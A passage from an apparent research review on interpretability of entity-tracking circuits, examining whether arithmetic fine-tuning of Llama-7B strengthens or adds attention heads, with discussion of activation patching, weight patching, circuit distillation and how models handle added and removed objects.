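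Disabling the right heads raises the base model to 77%, closing eleven of the sixteen points between it and Goat-7B without any training. Arithmetic training might therefore have improved the lookup partly by reducing interference from other heads, which is different from strengthening or enlarging the circuit. Goat-7B leads the base model by four points when only the Goat-7B circuit is running, but FLoat-7B leads it by thirteen when only the FLoat-7B circuit is running, so the remaining advantage depends heavily on which list of heads the experimenter uses.

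#### Evidence that something did change

Some evidence suggests that the fine-tuned models don't use only the base circuit's heads. The two arithmetic models share 69 nodes that are missing from the base circuit, too many to be a coincidence. Two separate training runs favoured the same extra heads, either because both strengthened them or because both started from a model in which these heads already helped.

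The Value Fetchers also reach later layers in the fine-tuned models. None of those in the base circuit are in the last two layers, but eleven in Goat-7B and six in FLoat-7B are. A longer candidate list could explain this too, since a search that selects 80 heads will include some that a search that selects 50 would not.

In the removal tests, taking all forty Value Fetchers out of the full base model lowers its accuracy to 19%, close to chance. Taking out 68 leaves Goat-7B at 41% and FLoat-7B at 51%. The arithmetic models lose more heads and keep more accuracy, so object fetching seems to be spread more widely in them, beyond even the larger circuits. Prakash and colleagues suggest that there are further fetching heads or backup heads. The higher accuracy may also be partly due to the thirteen base-model Value Fetchers that are missing from group A in FLoat-7B, since removing that group left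 them running. The same is true of Goat-7B.

They also argue that the heads fine-tuning added to the circuit do the same job as the original ones. They applied DCM, the method that learns which heads carry the object and which carry its position, to the larger circuits and found the same division of functions. The match is looser than their phrase "the exact same functionality" implies. In the base circuit, DCM selected 59 of the 72 nodes (82%) for their group's main function. In Goat-7B it selected 89 of 175 and in FLoat-7B 95 of 175, a little over half. The function of the other nodes, including all 77 Structure Readers in the two models, is unknown. Nothing suggests that these nodes follow a different procedure, but the tests covered only the object, the label and the position.

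The strongest claim, that fine-tuning added nothing to the circuit, has been neither established nor refuted, and the claim that it added about a hundred heads is no better supported. Two experiments that take little compute would help. One could search Llama-7B again with 200 candidates, or apply a single automatic cutoff to all four models. One could also disable the 121 extra nodes in the full base model and in the full arithmetic models. If fine-tuning brought these nodes into the circuit, the arithmetic models should lose much more accuracy than the base model.

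### How later papers cite the result

The paper contains evidence for both strengthened heads and additional ones, so later papers have cited it for both. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as evidence that fine-tuning can preserve and strengthen existing mechanisms "rather than construct new ones". *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) cites it and another study for the idea that fine-tuning creates additional circuits.

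Nuti and colleagues use that idea as a starting point for measuring how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. They imagine a pretrained model as a collection of circuits and a fine-tuned model as the same collection plus some new ones. What fine-tuning contributes at layer $l$ is then

$$\mathrm{FTC}_l = f^{\mathrm{FT}}(x_l, l) - f^{\mathrm{PT}}(x_l, l)$$

where $x_l$ is the residual stream of the fine-tuned model as it enters the layer, and the two functions are what the fine-tuned and the pretrained version of that layer would add to it. They go on to show that this subtraction is valid for any fine-tuned model, whether or not it has separate circuits. The measure therefore does not depend on which reading of Prakash and colleagues is right.

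The formula also shows why the two readings are hard to tell apart. If an old head writes the same vector as before but 20% longer, the subtraction leaves a fifth of the original vector. It would leave the same thing if the old head were unchanged and a small new head wrote that fifth. Whether training "strengthened" or "added" something therefore depends partly on what one counts. Counting whole heads gives an answer, but only after deciding how much a head must contribute to belong to the circuit, and Prakash and colleagues set that threshold differently for the base model.

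*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, groups the box-task study with others that examine tasks a pretrained model already does well, and instead studies mathematical tasks where fine-tuning brings larger gains. Llama-7B's 66% on the box task left plenty of room to improve, but it was far above the 14% that guessing would give. Fine-tuning can strengthen a procedure only if the model already has one. Results on other tasks are mixed. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that the heads that make a model follow misleading hints exist before it becomes an assistant, while *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Mistral-7B replaced many critical components, even on a task it had already mastered.

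### One base model, three descendants

All of this evidence comes from one base model, one version of the box task without operations, and three fine-tuned models. Only the two arithmetic models improved at the lookup, and both had essentially the same kind of training, one through LoRA and the other through full fine-tuning. The original circuit survives full fine-tuning about as well as it survives LoRA, so LoRA's limits on how much a model can change do not explain its survival. Prakash and colleagues say that finding out whether this is typical will take more tasks and more models.

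They are less cautious in their ethics statement, where they suggest that training base models responsibly can greatly reduce the risk that fine-tuning introduces new biases or dangerous behaviours. That would follow only if fine-tuning in general rarely adds anything, but their evidence comes from a harmless lookup task, and even there they report additions.

### Code training has not had the same test

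No published study appears to have compared a base model's circuits with those of the same model after further training on code, so it is unclear whether code training also strengthens existing heads.

Several studies come close to comparing the heads of a base model with those of its fine-tuned version. Kim and colleagues tested five such pairs, but measured only accuracy. Tang and colleagues traced circuits in Code Llama 13B, but not in its base model, Llama 2 13B. Oh and Demberg examined four instruction-tuned models, also without their base versions. Dai and colleagues studied FLoat-7B, which was fine-tuned on arithmetic, though they describe it as fine-tuned on code. They looked for a direction that encodes order, not for a set of heads.

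As a result, there is no circuit comparison for the kind of training with the best behavioural evidence. The existing comparison is for arithmetic training, which improved tracking in one format and made it slightly worse in another. It would be risky to assume that the same mechanism explains the effects of both kinds of training, especially since Code Llama's extra training was on a much larger scale, which gave it far more opportunity to reorganise the model.

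Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B are the obvious pair to test. For this pair, Kim and colleagues found a gain on untouched boxes about as large as the one in Goat-7B, and Tang and colleagues have already searched for the circuit in Code Llama 13B. They used the object-first word order, and for the opening description their elbow rule selected 45, 26, 25 and 10 heads for groups A to D. Someone would have to run the same search with the same rule in Llama 2 13B, and then run each model's circuit in the other. If the Llama 2 circuit did better in Code Llama than in Llama 2, that would extend the arithmetic result to code. If the circuit's accuracy collapsed in Code Llama while the full model's rose, the gain from code would have a different explanation.

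## Which step gets stronger

The arithmetic models Goat-7B and FLoat-7B answer 82% of the box questions correctly and Llama-7B answers 66%, although all three find the object in much the same way. Prakash and colleagues tried to find which step of the lookup the arithmetic models do better. In one experiment they patched each group of heads separately inside each model. In another they copied the outputs of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B.

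### The old heads in each model

The within-model experiment used the heads that DCM had selected in Llama-7B and repeated the object, label and position tests in Llama-7B, Vicuna-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. Both prompts in each test ran in the same model, so no activations were moved between models.

In all four models, the Value Fetchers carried the object and the two position groups carried its place in the list. The Value Fetchers passed on the right object more often in the fine-tuned models than in Llama-7B, by about 20% in Goat-7B. The position groups did about as well in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and clearly better only in FLoat-7B.

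The higher score for the Value Fetchers is weak evidence that they themselves improved. In the object test, the patch can produce "cup" only if the model had already found the cup in the alternate run. Goat-7B finds the right object in 82% of ordinary prompts and Llama-7B in 66%, so Goat-7B should pass this test about 24% more often even if its Value Fetchers have the same weights and only receive better information about where the object is. The measured improvement is about that size.

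The position scores are harder to explain. In the position test, the Value Fetchers have to use the patched signal to fetch an object, so better Value Fetchers should have raised Goat-7B's score there too. But it hardly changed. One possible but untested reason is that Goat-7B spreads the position signal over more heads than the five Position Transmitters that the experimenters patched. The other heads would keep sending the original position and weaken the effect of the patch.

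### Cross-model activation patching

To compare the models directly, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP). Suppose the prompt asks about Box R, which contains the cup:

1. Run Goat-7B on the prompt and store the outputs of the chosen heads, for example its Position Transmitters at the last token.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
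3. Let the rest of Llama-7B respond with its own weights, and record whether it answers "cup".
4. Repeat this over many prompts and compare the accuracy with Llama-7B's usual 66% and Goat-7B's 82%.

This could easily have failed, because later parts of a model respond only to particular directions in the residual stream. If training had made Goat-7B write "third" along a new direction, Llama-7B's Value Fetchers would not have responded to it, and accuracy would have fallen. Accuracy could also have fallen if the direction were the same but the vectors were much longer or shorter than those Llama-7B's later layers normally receive.

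They patched the heads that DCM selected in each arithmetic model's own circuit, plus all the Structure Readers, whose function is unknown. The table gives the number of heads in each patch. A head is "new" if it was not in the same group of the base model's circuit. The counts of new heads for groups A to C are minimums, because the selected heads may not include every head shared with the base model's circuit.

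| Group | From Goat-7B: heads patched (new) | From FLoat-7B: heads patched (new) | Effect on Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Value Fetcher | 56 (at least 29) | 60 (at least 33) | reaches the arithmetic model's accuracy |
| B, Position Transmitter | 15 (at least 9) | 13 (at least 6) | improves substantially, but less |
| C, Position Detector | 18 (at least 2) | 22 (at least 7) | no gain reported |
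| D, Structure Reader | 39 (34) | 38 (33) | no gain reported |

The Value Fetchers alone closed the whole gap. Prakash and colleagues infer that the Value Fetchers' outputs represent the correct object better, and that the Position Transmitters send a better positional signal. They also note that the base model could use both improvements.

The Position Transmitters are better evidence of a shared code than the Value Fetchers. A Value Fetcher mostly has to raise the logit of "cup", and all the models turn vectors into words in nearly the same way. A Position Transmitter's output has to direct Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers to the right object, which works only if both models represent position similarly. The FLoat-7B result is also stronger evidence than the Goat-7B result, because LoRA left less room for Goat-7B's code to change.

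### From better outputs to stronger heads

The conclusion that training strengthened the existing heads depends on four claims:

- The base model and the arithmetic models use the same heads.
- Those heads do the same job in each model.
- The arithmetic models' advantage passes through those heads.
- Training changed the weights of those heads, and this produced the advantage.

There is good evidence that most heads in the old circuit are shared, and that the heads carrying the object or its position have shared roles. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs with CMAP is enough to reproduce the advantage, which supports the claim about where the advantage passes but not the claim about weights.

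A head's output depends on its weights and on the residual stream it reads. Call the head $h$, with weights from the base model ($B$) or the tuned model ($T$), and call the residual stream in each model $r_B$ or $r_T$. CMAP makes this replacement:

$$h_B(r_B) \;\longrightarrow\; h_T(r_T)$$

Fine-tuning changes both a head's weights and its input $r_T$. This input contains everything that earlier heads and MLPs in the tuned model have written, so a late head's output includes the effects of any upstream improvement.

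As an invented example, suppose training changed only one MLP in layer 9, sharpening the position signal. In Llama-7B, a Value Fetcher puts 40% of its attention on "cup" and 30% on the object next to it. In the tuned model, the same head, with unchanged weights, gets a more precise query and puts 75% on "cup". Copying its output into Llama-7B would raise accuracy, just as it would if training had improved the Value Fetcher itself.

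For this reason, the full recovery at the last step of the circuit is nearly what one would expect wherever the change occurred. But it does show that the arithmetic models do not need better late MLPs to answer more questions correctly, because Llama-7B's own late MLPs were running during the patch. They also do not need other heads to interfere less, because any negative heads in Llama-7B were still active and the patched Value Fetchers overcame them.

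Patching the Position Transmitters produces the gain, but patching the Position Detectors apparently does not. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to arise after the Position Detectors write their output, perhaps through the Position Transmitters' own weights. It could also arise at the label in the question, through MLPs or heads outside the patch, since the Position Transmitters copy from the whole residual stream there. The rest arises later, at the Value Fetchers or at the object tokens they read.

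This is harder to interpret because more than half of the Value Fetchers in each patch were not in the base circuit's Value Fetcher group. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the gain comes both from these additional heads and from heads that the models share, but they did not patch the two sets separately. A simple way to separate them would be to patch only the 27 Value Fetchers that each arithmetic model shares with Llama-7B. Patching 27 random heads from the same layers would be a useful control, because copying enough heads from one model into another must eventually make the second behave like the first.

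They also patched only from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. Patching Llama-7B's Value Fetcher outputs into Goat-7B would show whether Goat-7B depends on its improved outputs or can reach the answer in other ways. The removal tests suggest it may have other ways, since it still scored 41% without its 68 Value Fetchers.

Patching between two models can also produce behaviour that neither has alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports patching between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In one pair, moving the tuned model's internal states into the base model at layer 12 shifted the base model's score to −0.48, although the tuned model itself scored only −0.04. A patched model that scores 82% may therefore work differently from the unpatched model with that score.

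#### A sharper signal that did not help

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* shows that an existing representation can improve without being the cause of better answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which raised its accuracy on them from 36.3% to 71.9%.

Llama-3.1-8B represents the numbers in these questions partly as points on circles, so that numbers with the same last digit, for example, lie close together. After training, the circles in layer 18 were much cleaner, but this strengthening of an existing representation doesn't seem to explain the improvement in accuracy. Copying only the coordinates on those circles from the tuned model into the base model raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than copying a random part of the vector of the same size. Copying the 16 directions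 along which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain from training.

CMAP on the box task copied the whole output of each head, so it doesn't show which part of the output raised accuracy. A natural next test would be to copy from FLoat-7B into Llama-7B only the part along the order direction that Dai and colleagues found. If accuracy rose, that would be good evidence that a clearer position signal caused the gain. If it did not, training would have improved something else in the output of these heads.

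### Changes while reading and changes while answering

The improvement may lie in how the tuned model reads the description of the boxes, or only in how it answers. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) developed a method that could distinguish these possibilities. As a transformer reads a text, it stores each token's keys and values so that later tokens can attend to them without recomputation. Loos and Eberle had the base model continue from a LoRA-tuned model's stored keys and values, and the tuned model continue from the base model's.

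The researchers trained three models of up to eight billion parameters on twelve narrow tasks each. Habits such as always answering in German mostly moved to the base model when it used the tuned model's store of the prompt, and mostly disappeared from the tuned model when it used the base model's store. With skills such as extracting records from text or converting spelling to pronunciation, the base model gained little from the tuned model's store, and the tuned model usually kept the skill when using the base model's store. The skill seems to lie mostly in what the tuned weights do while the model writes its answer.

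This pattern suggests that the box-task gain from arithmetic fine-tuning would arise mostly at the last token, where the Position Transmitters and Value Fetchers act and where the gains appeared in the CMAP experiments. The comparison is only suggestive, because Goat-7B was not trained on box tracking, and Loos and Eberle found that fully fine-tuned models relied less on the store than LoRA models did.

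The test would be quick to run. Llama-7B would receive Goat-7B's keys and values for every token before the final "the" and process only that "the" with its own weights. Accuracy near 82% would mean that the improvement happens at the earlier tokens, and accuracy near 66% would mean that it happens at the last one.

### Weight patching

To find out where training made the change, an experimenter has to move weights instead of outputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, did this for a different ability, following instructions such as "write in capital letters". They put the tuned weights of one component into the base model and ran it on the same input. In the notation above, the replacement is

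$$h_B(r_B) \;\longrightarrow\; h_T(r_B)$$

The head now has its tuned weights but still reads the base model's residual stream. If the model improves, the change in that head's weights causes at least part of the gain. A head that only passes on better information from upstream will show a large effect under CMAP and almost none in this test.

For an attention head, they moved the weights that compute its query and its output. Recent Llama models share key and value weights among several heads, so moving those would have changed other heads as well. For the MLPs, they moved one neuron at a time. They scored each component by the share of the gap between the models that it closed:

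$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}} \text{ with } c \text{ from } M_{\text{tuned}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}\right]$$

Here $F$ measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction that represents the instruction. A score of 0 means the component's new weights had no effect, and a score of 1 means they closed the whole gap. For the box task, $F$ could be the logit of the correct object.

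Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with cross-model activation patching on the same inputs. Activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mostly MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and route a signal that training had written into the neurons.

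If the box task works the same way, the improvement would show up in the Value Fetchers, but the altered weights would be elsewhere, perhaps in MLPs that Prakash and colleagues left out of their circuit. Instruction following and looking up an object are very different tasks, though, so the comparison is only a reason to run the experiment.

No published study appears to have applied weight patching to entity tracking. Sun and colleagues tested only instruction following, along with a method for merging models. Compute time would not prevent such a study. Testing every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B took them about 18 minutes on three consumer graphics cards. Neurons are far more numerous, and testing them all exactly in Llama-2-13B took about 20 days of computation, but a gradient-based approximation took 28 seconds. The approximation found about half of the top neurons identified by exact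 testing in that model, and 80% in a 3B model.

A sensible version of this experiment for the box task would copy the weights of the shared Value Fetchers, the shared Position Transmitters and the MLPs from FLoat-7B into Llama-7B, one group at a time. A negative result would need careful interpretation, because training may have changed several components in ways that work only together, and copying them separately would miss the effect.

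### Circuit Distillation

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) provides the best evidence that the arithmetic effect extends beyond the original Llama-7B. Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 3 on the arithmetic data used for Goat-7B, then tested them on the box task in the object-first format. The table gives accuracy before and after the arithmetic training, both with every head running and with only the tracking circuit running normally.

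| Model | All heads (%) | Circuit only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 68 → 77 | 65 → 69 |
| Llama 3 3B | 72 → 83 | 70 → 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73 → 85 | 72 → 81 |

All three models improved by 9 to 12 points. As in Llama-7B, the circuit alone improved less than the full model, most clearly in the smaller models. The reported faithfulness of 0.89 for the tuned 8B model doesn't match these accuracies, which give 81/85, or 0.95.

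The main purpose of their study was to transfer the skill to smaller models. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the answers of a larger "teacher". Wadhwa and colleagues also trained the student's tracking heads to respond like the teacher's. The teacher was the arithmetic-tuned 8B model, and the students were the untuned 1B and 3B models. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \bigl(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(K_s^{(c)}, K_t^{(c)})\bigr)$$

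with $\lambda = 0.5$. For each matched pair of heads $c$, the tables $K_s$ and $K_t$ record how similar the head's outputs are for every two prompts in a batch, in the student and in the teacher. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables and equals 1 when they have the same pattern. It works for heads of different sizes because it never compares their outputs directly.

They trained only the heads in the student's circuit, about 11% of the attention heads in the 3B model, and froze almost everything else. The results for the 3B student were:

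- 72% before training
- 78% after ordinary distillation of the whole model
- 77% after training only the circuit heads on the teacher's answers
- 82% after also aligning those heads with the teacher's
- 63% after aligning them with randomly chosen heads from the teacher

The 1B student reached 77% with aligned heads and 75% with ordinary distillation of the whole model. Both differences from ordinary distillation were statistically significant. In the 1B student, aligned training also raised three Value Fetchers' attention to the correct object from 37% to 56%.

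These results show that changing the weights of a small set of existing tracking heads is enough to raise accuracy by about ten points. This makes the strengthening account plausible for arithmetic training too, but doesn't confirm it, because Wadhwa and colleagues chose in advance which heads would change, whereas arithmetic training could change any head. They used arithmetic-tuned teachers because they took the earlier account of Llama-7B as established.

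The method Wadhwa and colleagues used to match heads, which they call heuristic, is also rough. They paired student and teacher heads whose disabling caused similar drops in accuracy, but they measured the teacher's drop from the student's starting accuracy instead of the teacher's own. If the student starts at 72% and the teacher at 85%, a student head is matched to a teacher head when disabling the first lowers accuracy by one point and disabling the second lowers it by fourteen. Random pairs did poorly, which suggests that the matching still captured something useful.

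In their results, training on arithmetic worked about as well for the box task as the best distillation on the task itself, in which the model learned from a teacher with aligned heads. The 3B model scored 83% after arithmetic training and 82% after distillation, and the 1B model scored 77% with both methods.

### Why arithmetic might help

Nobody has shown why training on arithmetic helps a model find objects in boxes. Any explanation has to fit three observations. The gain appears in Llama-7B and in three sizes of Llama 3, so it isn't specific to one model. Tuning on conversations improved Vicuna-7B by only one point, so further training alone is not enough. The gain also depends on the format of the task. Kim and colleagues found that when the text named the box before the object, FLoat-7B got worse at boxes that no operation had changed.

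Kim and Schuster explained the effect of training on code by pointing out that programmers have to keep track of variables. This explanation does not fit Goat well, because its training data consists of arithmetic expressions with no named variables.

Arithmetic may instead train a model to fetch items by their place in a sequence, a conjecture that fits the circuit better. Llama-7B splits numbers into single digits. To add 4827 and 3159, it has to find the 2 and the 5, which are in the same place in their numbers, and then the 8 and the 1. Finding the third object in a list is a similar operation. If the same heads do both, training on arithmetic would strengthen the position signal and the final fetch, the two steps that improved Llama-7B under CMAP. The conjecture might also explain the loss in the other format, where copying the words after the box label works better than searching by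 position. No experiment has tested this, and nobody has shown that the tracking heads are active during arithmetic.

Another conjecture is that arithmetic training mainly teaches the model to give short, exact answers based on the prompt instead of likely continuations of ordinary text. Heads that push towards other continuations would then interfere less. This would fit the finding that Llama-7B reaches 77% when only the heads of Goat-7B's circuit are running, but not the CMAP result, in which Llama-7B reached the full 82% with most of its other heads still running.

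Fine-tuning Llama-7B on two artificial tasks could distinguish between these explanations. In one, the model would name the third or fifth word in a list, which involves selecting by position but no arithmetic. In the other, it would answer single-digit sums, which require exact answers but almost no selection by position. If only the list task improved box tracking, that would strongly support the explanation based on position.

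### Following the heads during training

All of these comparisons use a model before training and a model after it. Prakash and colleagues left to future work when and how the improvement develops during fine-tuning, and no published study appears to have followed this circuit through arithmetic training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that most of this research treats a trained model as static.

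Wadhwa and colleagues came closest, tracking how similar the 1B student's tracking heads were to the teacher's during distillation. The similarity rose steadily when the loss rewarded it and hardly changed when the student learned from the answers alone. The student's accuracy improved in both cases, so a model can get better at the task without its heads becoming more like those of an arithmetic-tuned teacher.

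Wang and colleagues studied fine-tuning on mathematical tasks by comparing circuits at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The circuits changed less as accuracy rose. Across three tasks, the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves. For the box circuit, the comparison between Llama-7B and the arithmetic models counted shared heads and checked connections only between whole groups of heads, so training could have rewired the links between individual heads while leaving mostly the same heads in the circuit.

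*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a less orderly process when a one-billion-parameter Llama model continues pretraining on new facts. The overlap with the model's original circuit fell sharply in the first epoch (the first pass through the data) and kept falling, while circuit accuracy rose and fell from epoch to epoch. Learning new facts is probably more disruptive than improving a lookup the model can already do, but the result shows that comparing only the start and end of training can miss a lot of change in between.

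For the box task, researchers could repeat the fine-tuning of Llama-7B on the arithmetic data, save a checkpoint every few hundred steps, and use CMAP to patch activations from each checkpoint into the original model. If the Position Transmitter patch began to help before the Value Fetcher patch overtook it, the gain probably started upstream and the fetching improved later. Weight patching from the same checkpoints would show which weights had changed at each stage.

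## Objects that are added, removed or swapped

The arithmetic-trained models became better at looking up fixed pairings of objects and boxes. Full entity tracking also involves changes to those pairings, and two 2026 studies used causal experiments to find out how models handle these changes. Tang and colleagues studied boxes that gain and lose objects, mainly in Code Llama 13B, with further tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. Oh and Demberg studied two boxes that swap contents, in two Gemma and two Llama models.

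Tang and colleagues kept the object-first word order of the Llama-7B experiments and brought the operations back. A shortened prompt in their format looks like this:

> The drum is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1, the shoe and the key are in Box 2. Put the lamp into Box 1. Remove the key from Box 2. Move the drum in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The answer is the cup, the lamp and the drum, in any order.

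### Adding an object

To study additions, Tang and colleagues used prompts in which the box in question started with one object and received another through a Put instruction. They ran the path-patching search twice on the same prompts, ranking heads once by their effect on the original object ("cup" in the example) and once by their effect on the added object ("lamp"). This gave them a description circuit and a Put circuit to compare.

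Both circuits have the four groups of attention heads found in Llama-7B. In the lamp example, the Structure Readers act at the "1" in the Put instruction and attend to that instruction. The Position Detectors attend from the "1" in the question to the "1" in the instruction. The Position Transmitters then carry the result to the last token, and the Value Fetchers attend to "lamp".

The circuits share some of their heads, but not evenly. Tang and colleagues measured the overlap between two groups $X$ and $Y$ as

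$$\frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

which equals 1 when the larger group contains all of the smaller one. The table gives the results for Code Llama 13B.

| Group | Heads, description circuit | Heads, Put circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Value Fetcher | 45 | 37 | the highest |
| B, Position Transmitter | 26 | 20 | substantial |
| C, Position Detector | 25 | 40 | minimal |
| D, Structure Reader | 10 | 21 | minimal |

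The two routes therefore start in mostly different heads and come together at the last token. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker for the Position Transmitters because its Put circuit has only four of them, compared with sixteen in the description circuit. Four shared heads would therefore count as complete overlap.

Different heads can still do the same job. To test this, Tang and colleagues replaced one group in the description circuit with the corresponding group from the Put circuit, disabled all other heads, and checked whether the original object was still among the two most probable next words. They also ran the test in the other direction. In Code Llama, exchanging the Structure Readers did the least harm, although the two groups have few heads in common. Tang and colleagues conclude that both sets attach objects to box labels. But an exchange would also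 do little harm if the group mattered little to begin with, as was partly true of the Structure Readers in Llama-7B, so the result should be compared with the accuracy when the group is removed. In Gemma 2 2B, all the groups except the Position Detectors could be exchanged without much loss.

#### A shared signal for position

The Position Transmitters in the two circuits also write their signal in the same form, as Tang and colleagues showed with a version of the position test used on Llama-7B. In one prompt, the queried box held the second object described and received the object in the first Put instruction. They copied the last token's state from this run into a run on another prompt, where the second object described was a piece of jade and the first Put instruction added a map. In the middle layers, the patch made the model predict "jade" and "map", which belonged to different boxes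 and were both wrong answers to that prompt's question.

To find the part of the vector that was responsible, they then used principal component analysis to split the space of the residual stream into directions and trained a mask to select the few needed to produce "jade". The directions selected for "jade" worked just as well for "map", and vice versa. The two sets overlapped most between layers 15 and 25 of Code Llama's 40. A similar test at the stage where the Value Fetchers copy the object found shared directions around layers 30 to 40.

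This is good evidence that the model uses the same final steps whether the answer is an added object or an original one, and that position in a list of statements is a general signal, not one limited to the opening description.

Code Llama often failed to list both objects after one was added. Its first word was one of the two correct objects in 91% of the prompts, but it gave the complete answer in only 19%. It usually named only the objects from the description or only those from the Put instruction. The experiments used only prompts where the first word was right and measured the prediction at that one token. They explain how the model can retrieve either object, but not how a model that succeeds lists both.

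### When the model works out the contents

Tang and colleagues found no sign that the models keep track of all seven boxes and update their contents after each instruction, as a reader might. They trained linear probes, a simple kind of probing classifier, on the last token of the prompt in Code Llama. One set of probes identified which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set judged only whether an object was in the box in question, and was right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

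The last token therefore holds information about one box and little about the others. The 90% figure overstates how well the probes work because most of the objects in a prompt are not in the box in question. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were in it.

The model could still have updated each box as it read the instruction about it. Tang and colleagues tested for this with probes at the box label in every operation, but the probes recovered only 29% of the objects in the box at that point. The model also didn't appear to replay the operations in order while processing the last token. If it had, the contents of the box before the final operation should have been readable in earlier layers than the contents after it, but both became readable in about the same layers. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

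Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the question. They contrast this with *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), which studied models trained or fine-tuned to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. According to Tang and colleagues, those models combine the swaps step by step through the layers. They suspect that their own prompts discourage this because each operation names the object it affects, so the model can find the answer without computing intermediate states. Training or fine-tuning on the sequential task may therefore produce a procedure that pretrained models do not use on boxes.

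### Removing an object

Path patching is used to find heads that make the right word more probable, but a model follows a Remove instruction correctly by leaving a word out. The usual paired prompts are also difficult to write, because many changes to a prompt would result in an instruction to remove an object that isn't there. Tang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with a Remove instruction to the same prompt without it.

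Adding the instruction raised the logits of most objects in the text. Tang and colleagues think the model gave more weight to anything mentioned. The removed object's logit rose least, so it fell behind the others in the ranking of possible next words. This happened even when the instruction concerned a different box from the one in question, although the effect was smaller.

This crude method gives the right answer in the original box task because no object appears in two boxes. Once someone removes the key from Box 2, it is not in any other box.

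#### Where the tag is

Tang and colleagues suspected that the model marks a removed object with a "remove tag" while processing the instruction. They trained 700 probes, one for each pairing of the 100 objects with the seven boxes, to predict whether the object had never been in the box, was in it now, or had been removed. The probes could detect this at two tokens in the instruction, the object and the box label, and were more accurate at the label.

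To find out which of these signals the model uses, they erased each in turn. For each of 100 prompts that the model had answered correctly, they took the vector at one token in one layer, removed the part that the probe read, and let the model answer again.

Erasing the signal at the object token in an early layer brought the removed object back into the answer. Erasing it at the box label did not, even across many layers at once, and neither did pushing the vector there towards "exists". The model's answer depends on the signal at the object token, even though the label holds a more accurate, box-specific record.

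The word order may contribute to this. In "Remove the key from Box 2", the key comes before the box, so a tag written at "key" cannot depend on which box is named. Tang and colleagues always put the object first. Testing instructions such as "From Box 2, remove the key", where the tag on the object could include the box, would show whether the models still use a global tag when they have an alternative.

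In long prompts, the signal at the label weakened steadily as operations accumulated, while the signal at the object stayed about as strong. Tang and colleagues suggest that this weakening is why models track objects better when they write out intermediate steps, since each step then covers a shorter stretch of text.

For a Put instruction, by contrast, erasing the "exists" signal worked better at the box label than at the object. Erasing it at the box label in certain early layers made the model drop the added object while still naming the original one. Tang and colleagues think the Structure Readers use this signal to attach an object to its box. That would fill a gap in the Llama-7B account, where the masking tests could not show what information the Structure Readers carry.

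#### Moves, and what is missing from the account

Tang and colleagues treat a Move as a removal followed by an addition, with a remove tag on the object and an "exists" tag at the destination. Erasing each tag had the same effects as in Remove and Put prompts. But the remove tag suppresses an object everywhere, so it should also suppress the object in its new box. When a model answers a question about a moved object correctly, the "exists" tag must outweigh the remove tag, and Tang and colleagues do not explain how.

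They found where the removal tag is and what effect it has, but they could not trace it to the answer through a chain of heads either. In one attempt, they tested whether the last token reads the tag as a position in the list, as it does with objects in the description, but the patch changed the answer as predicted in at most about 15% of cases. Suppression was stronger for objects near the box, which hints at a weak position-specific mechanism. This pattern disappeared in Code Llama when the prompt included two solved examples, but not in Gemma 2 9B.

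### Three failures that the tag predicts

If the remove tag works on the object and not on its pairing with a box, the model should make mistakes whenever the same object can still be somewhere. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations that the original task leaves out:

- **An impossible removal.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
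- **The same object in two boxes.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- **An object that comes back.** The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then to put the peach in Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

The degeneration rate is the share of prompts in which the model omits the object, as if it were no longer in any box. Tang and colleagues then erased the tag at the object token in those prompts and counted how often the model included the object in its answer again.

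| Situation | Code Llama 13B: degeneration rate (%) | Repaired (%) | Llama 3.1 70B: degeneration rate (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible removal | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Same object in two boxes | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
| Object that comes back | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

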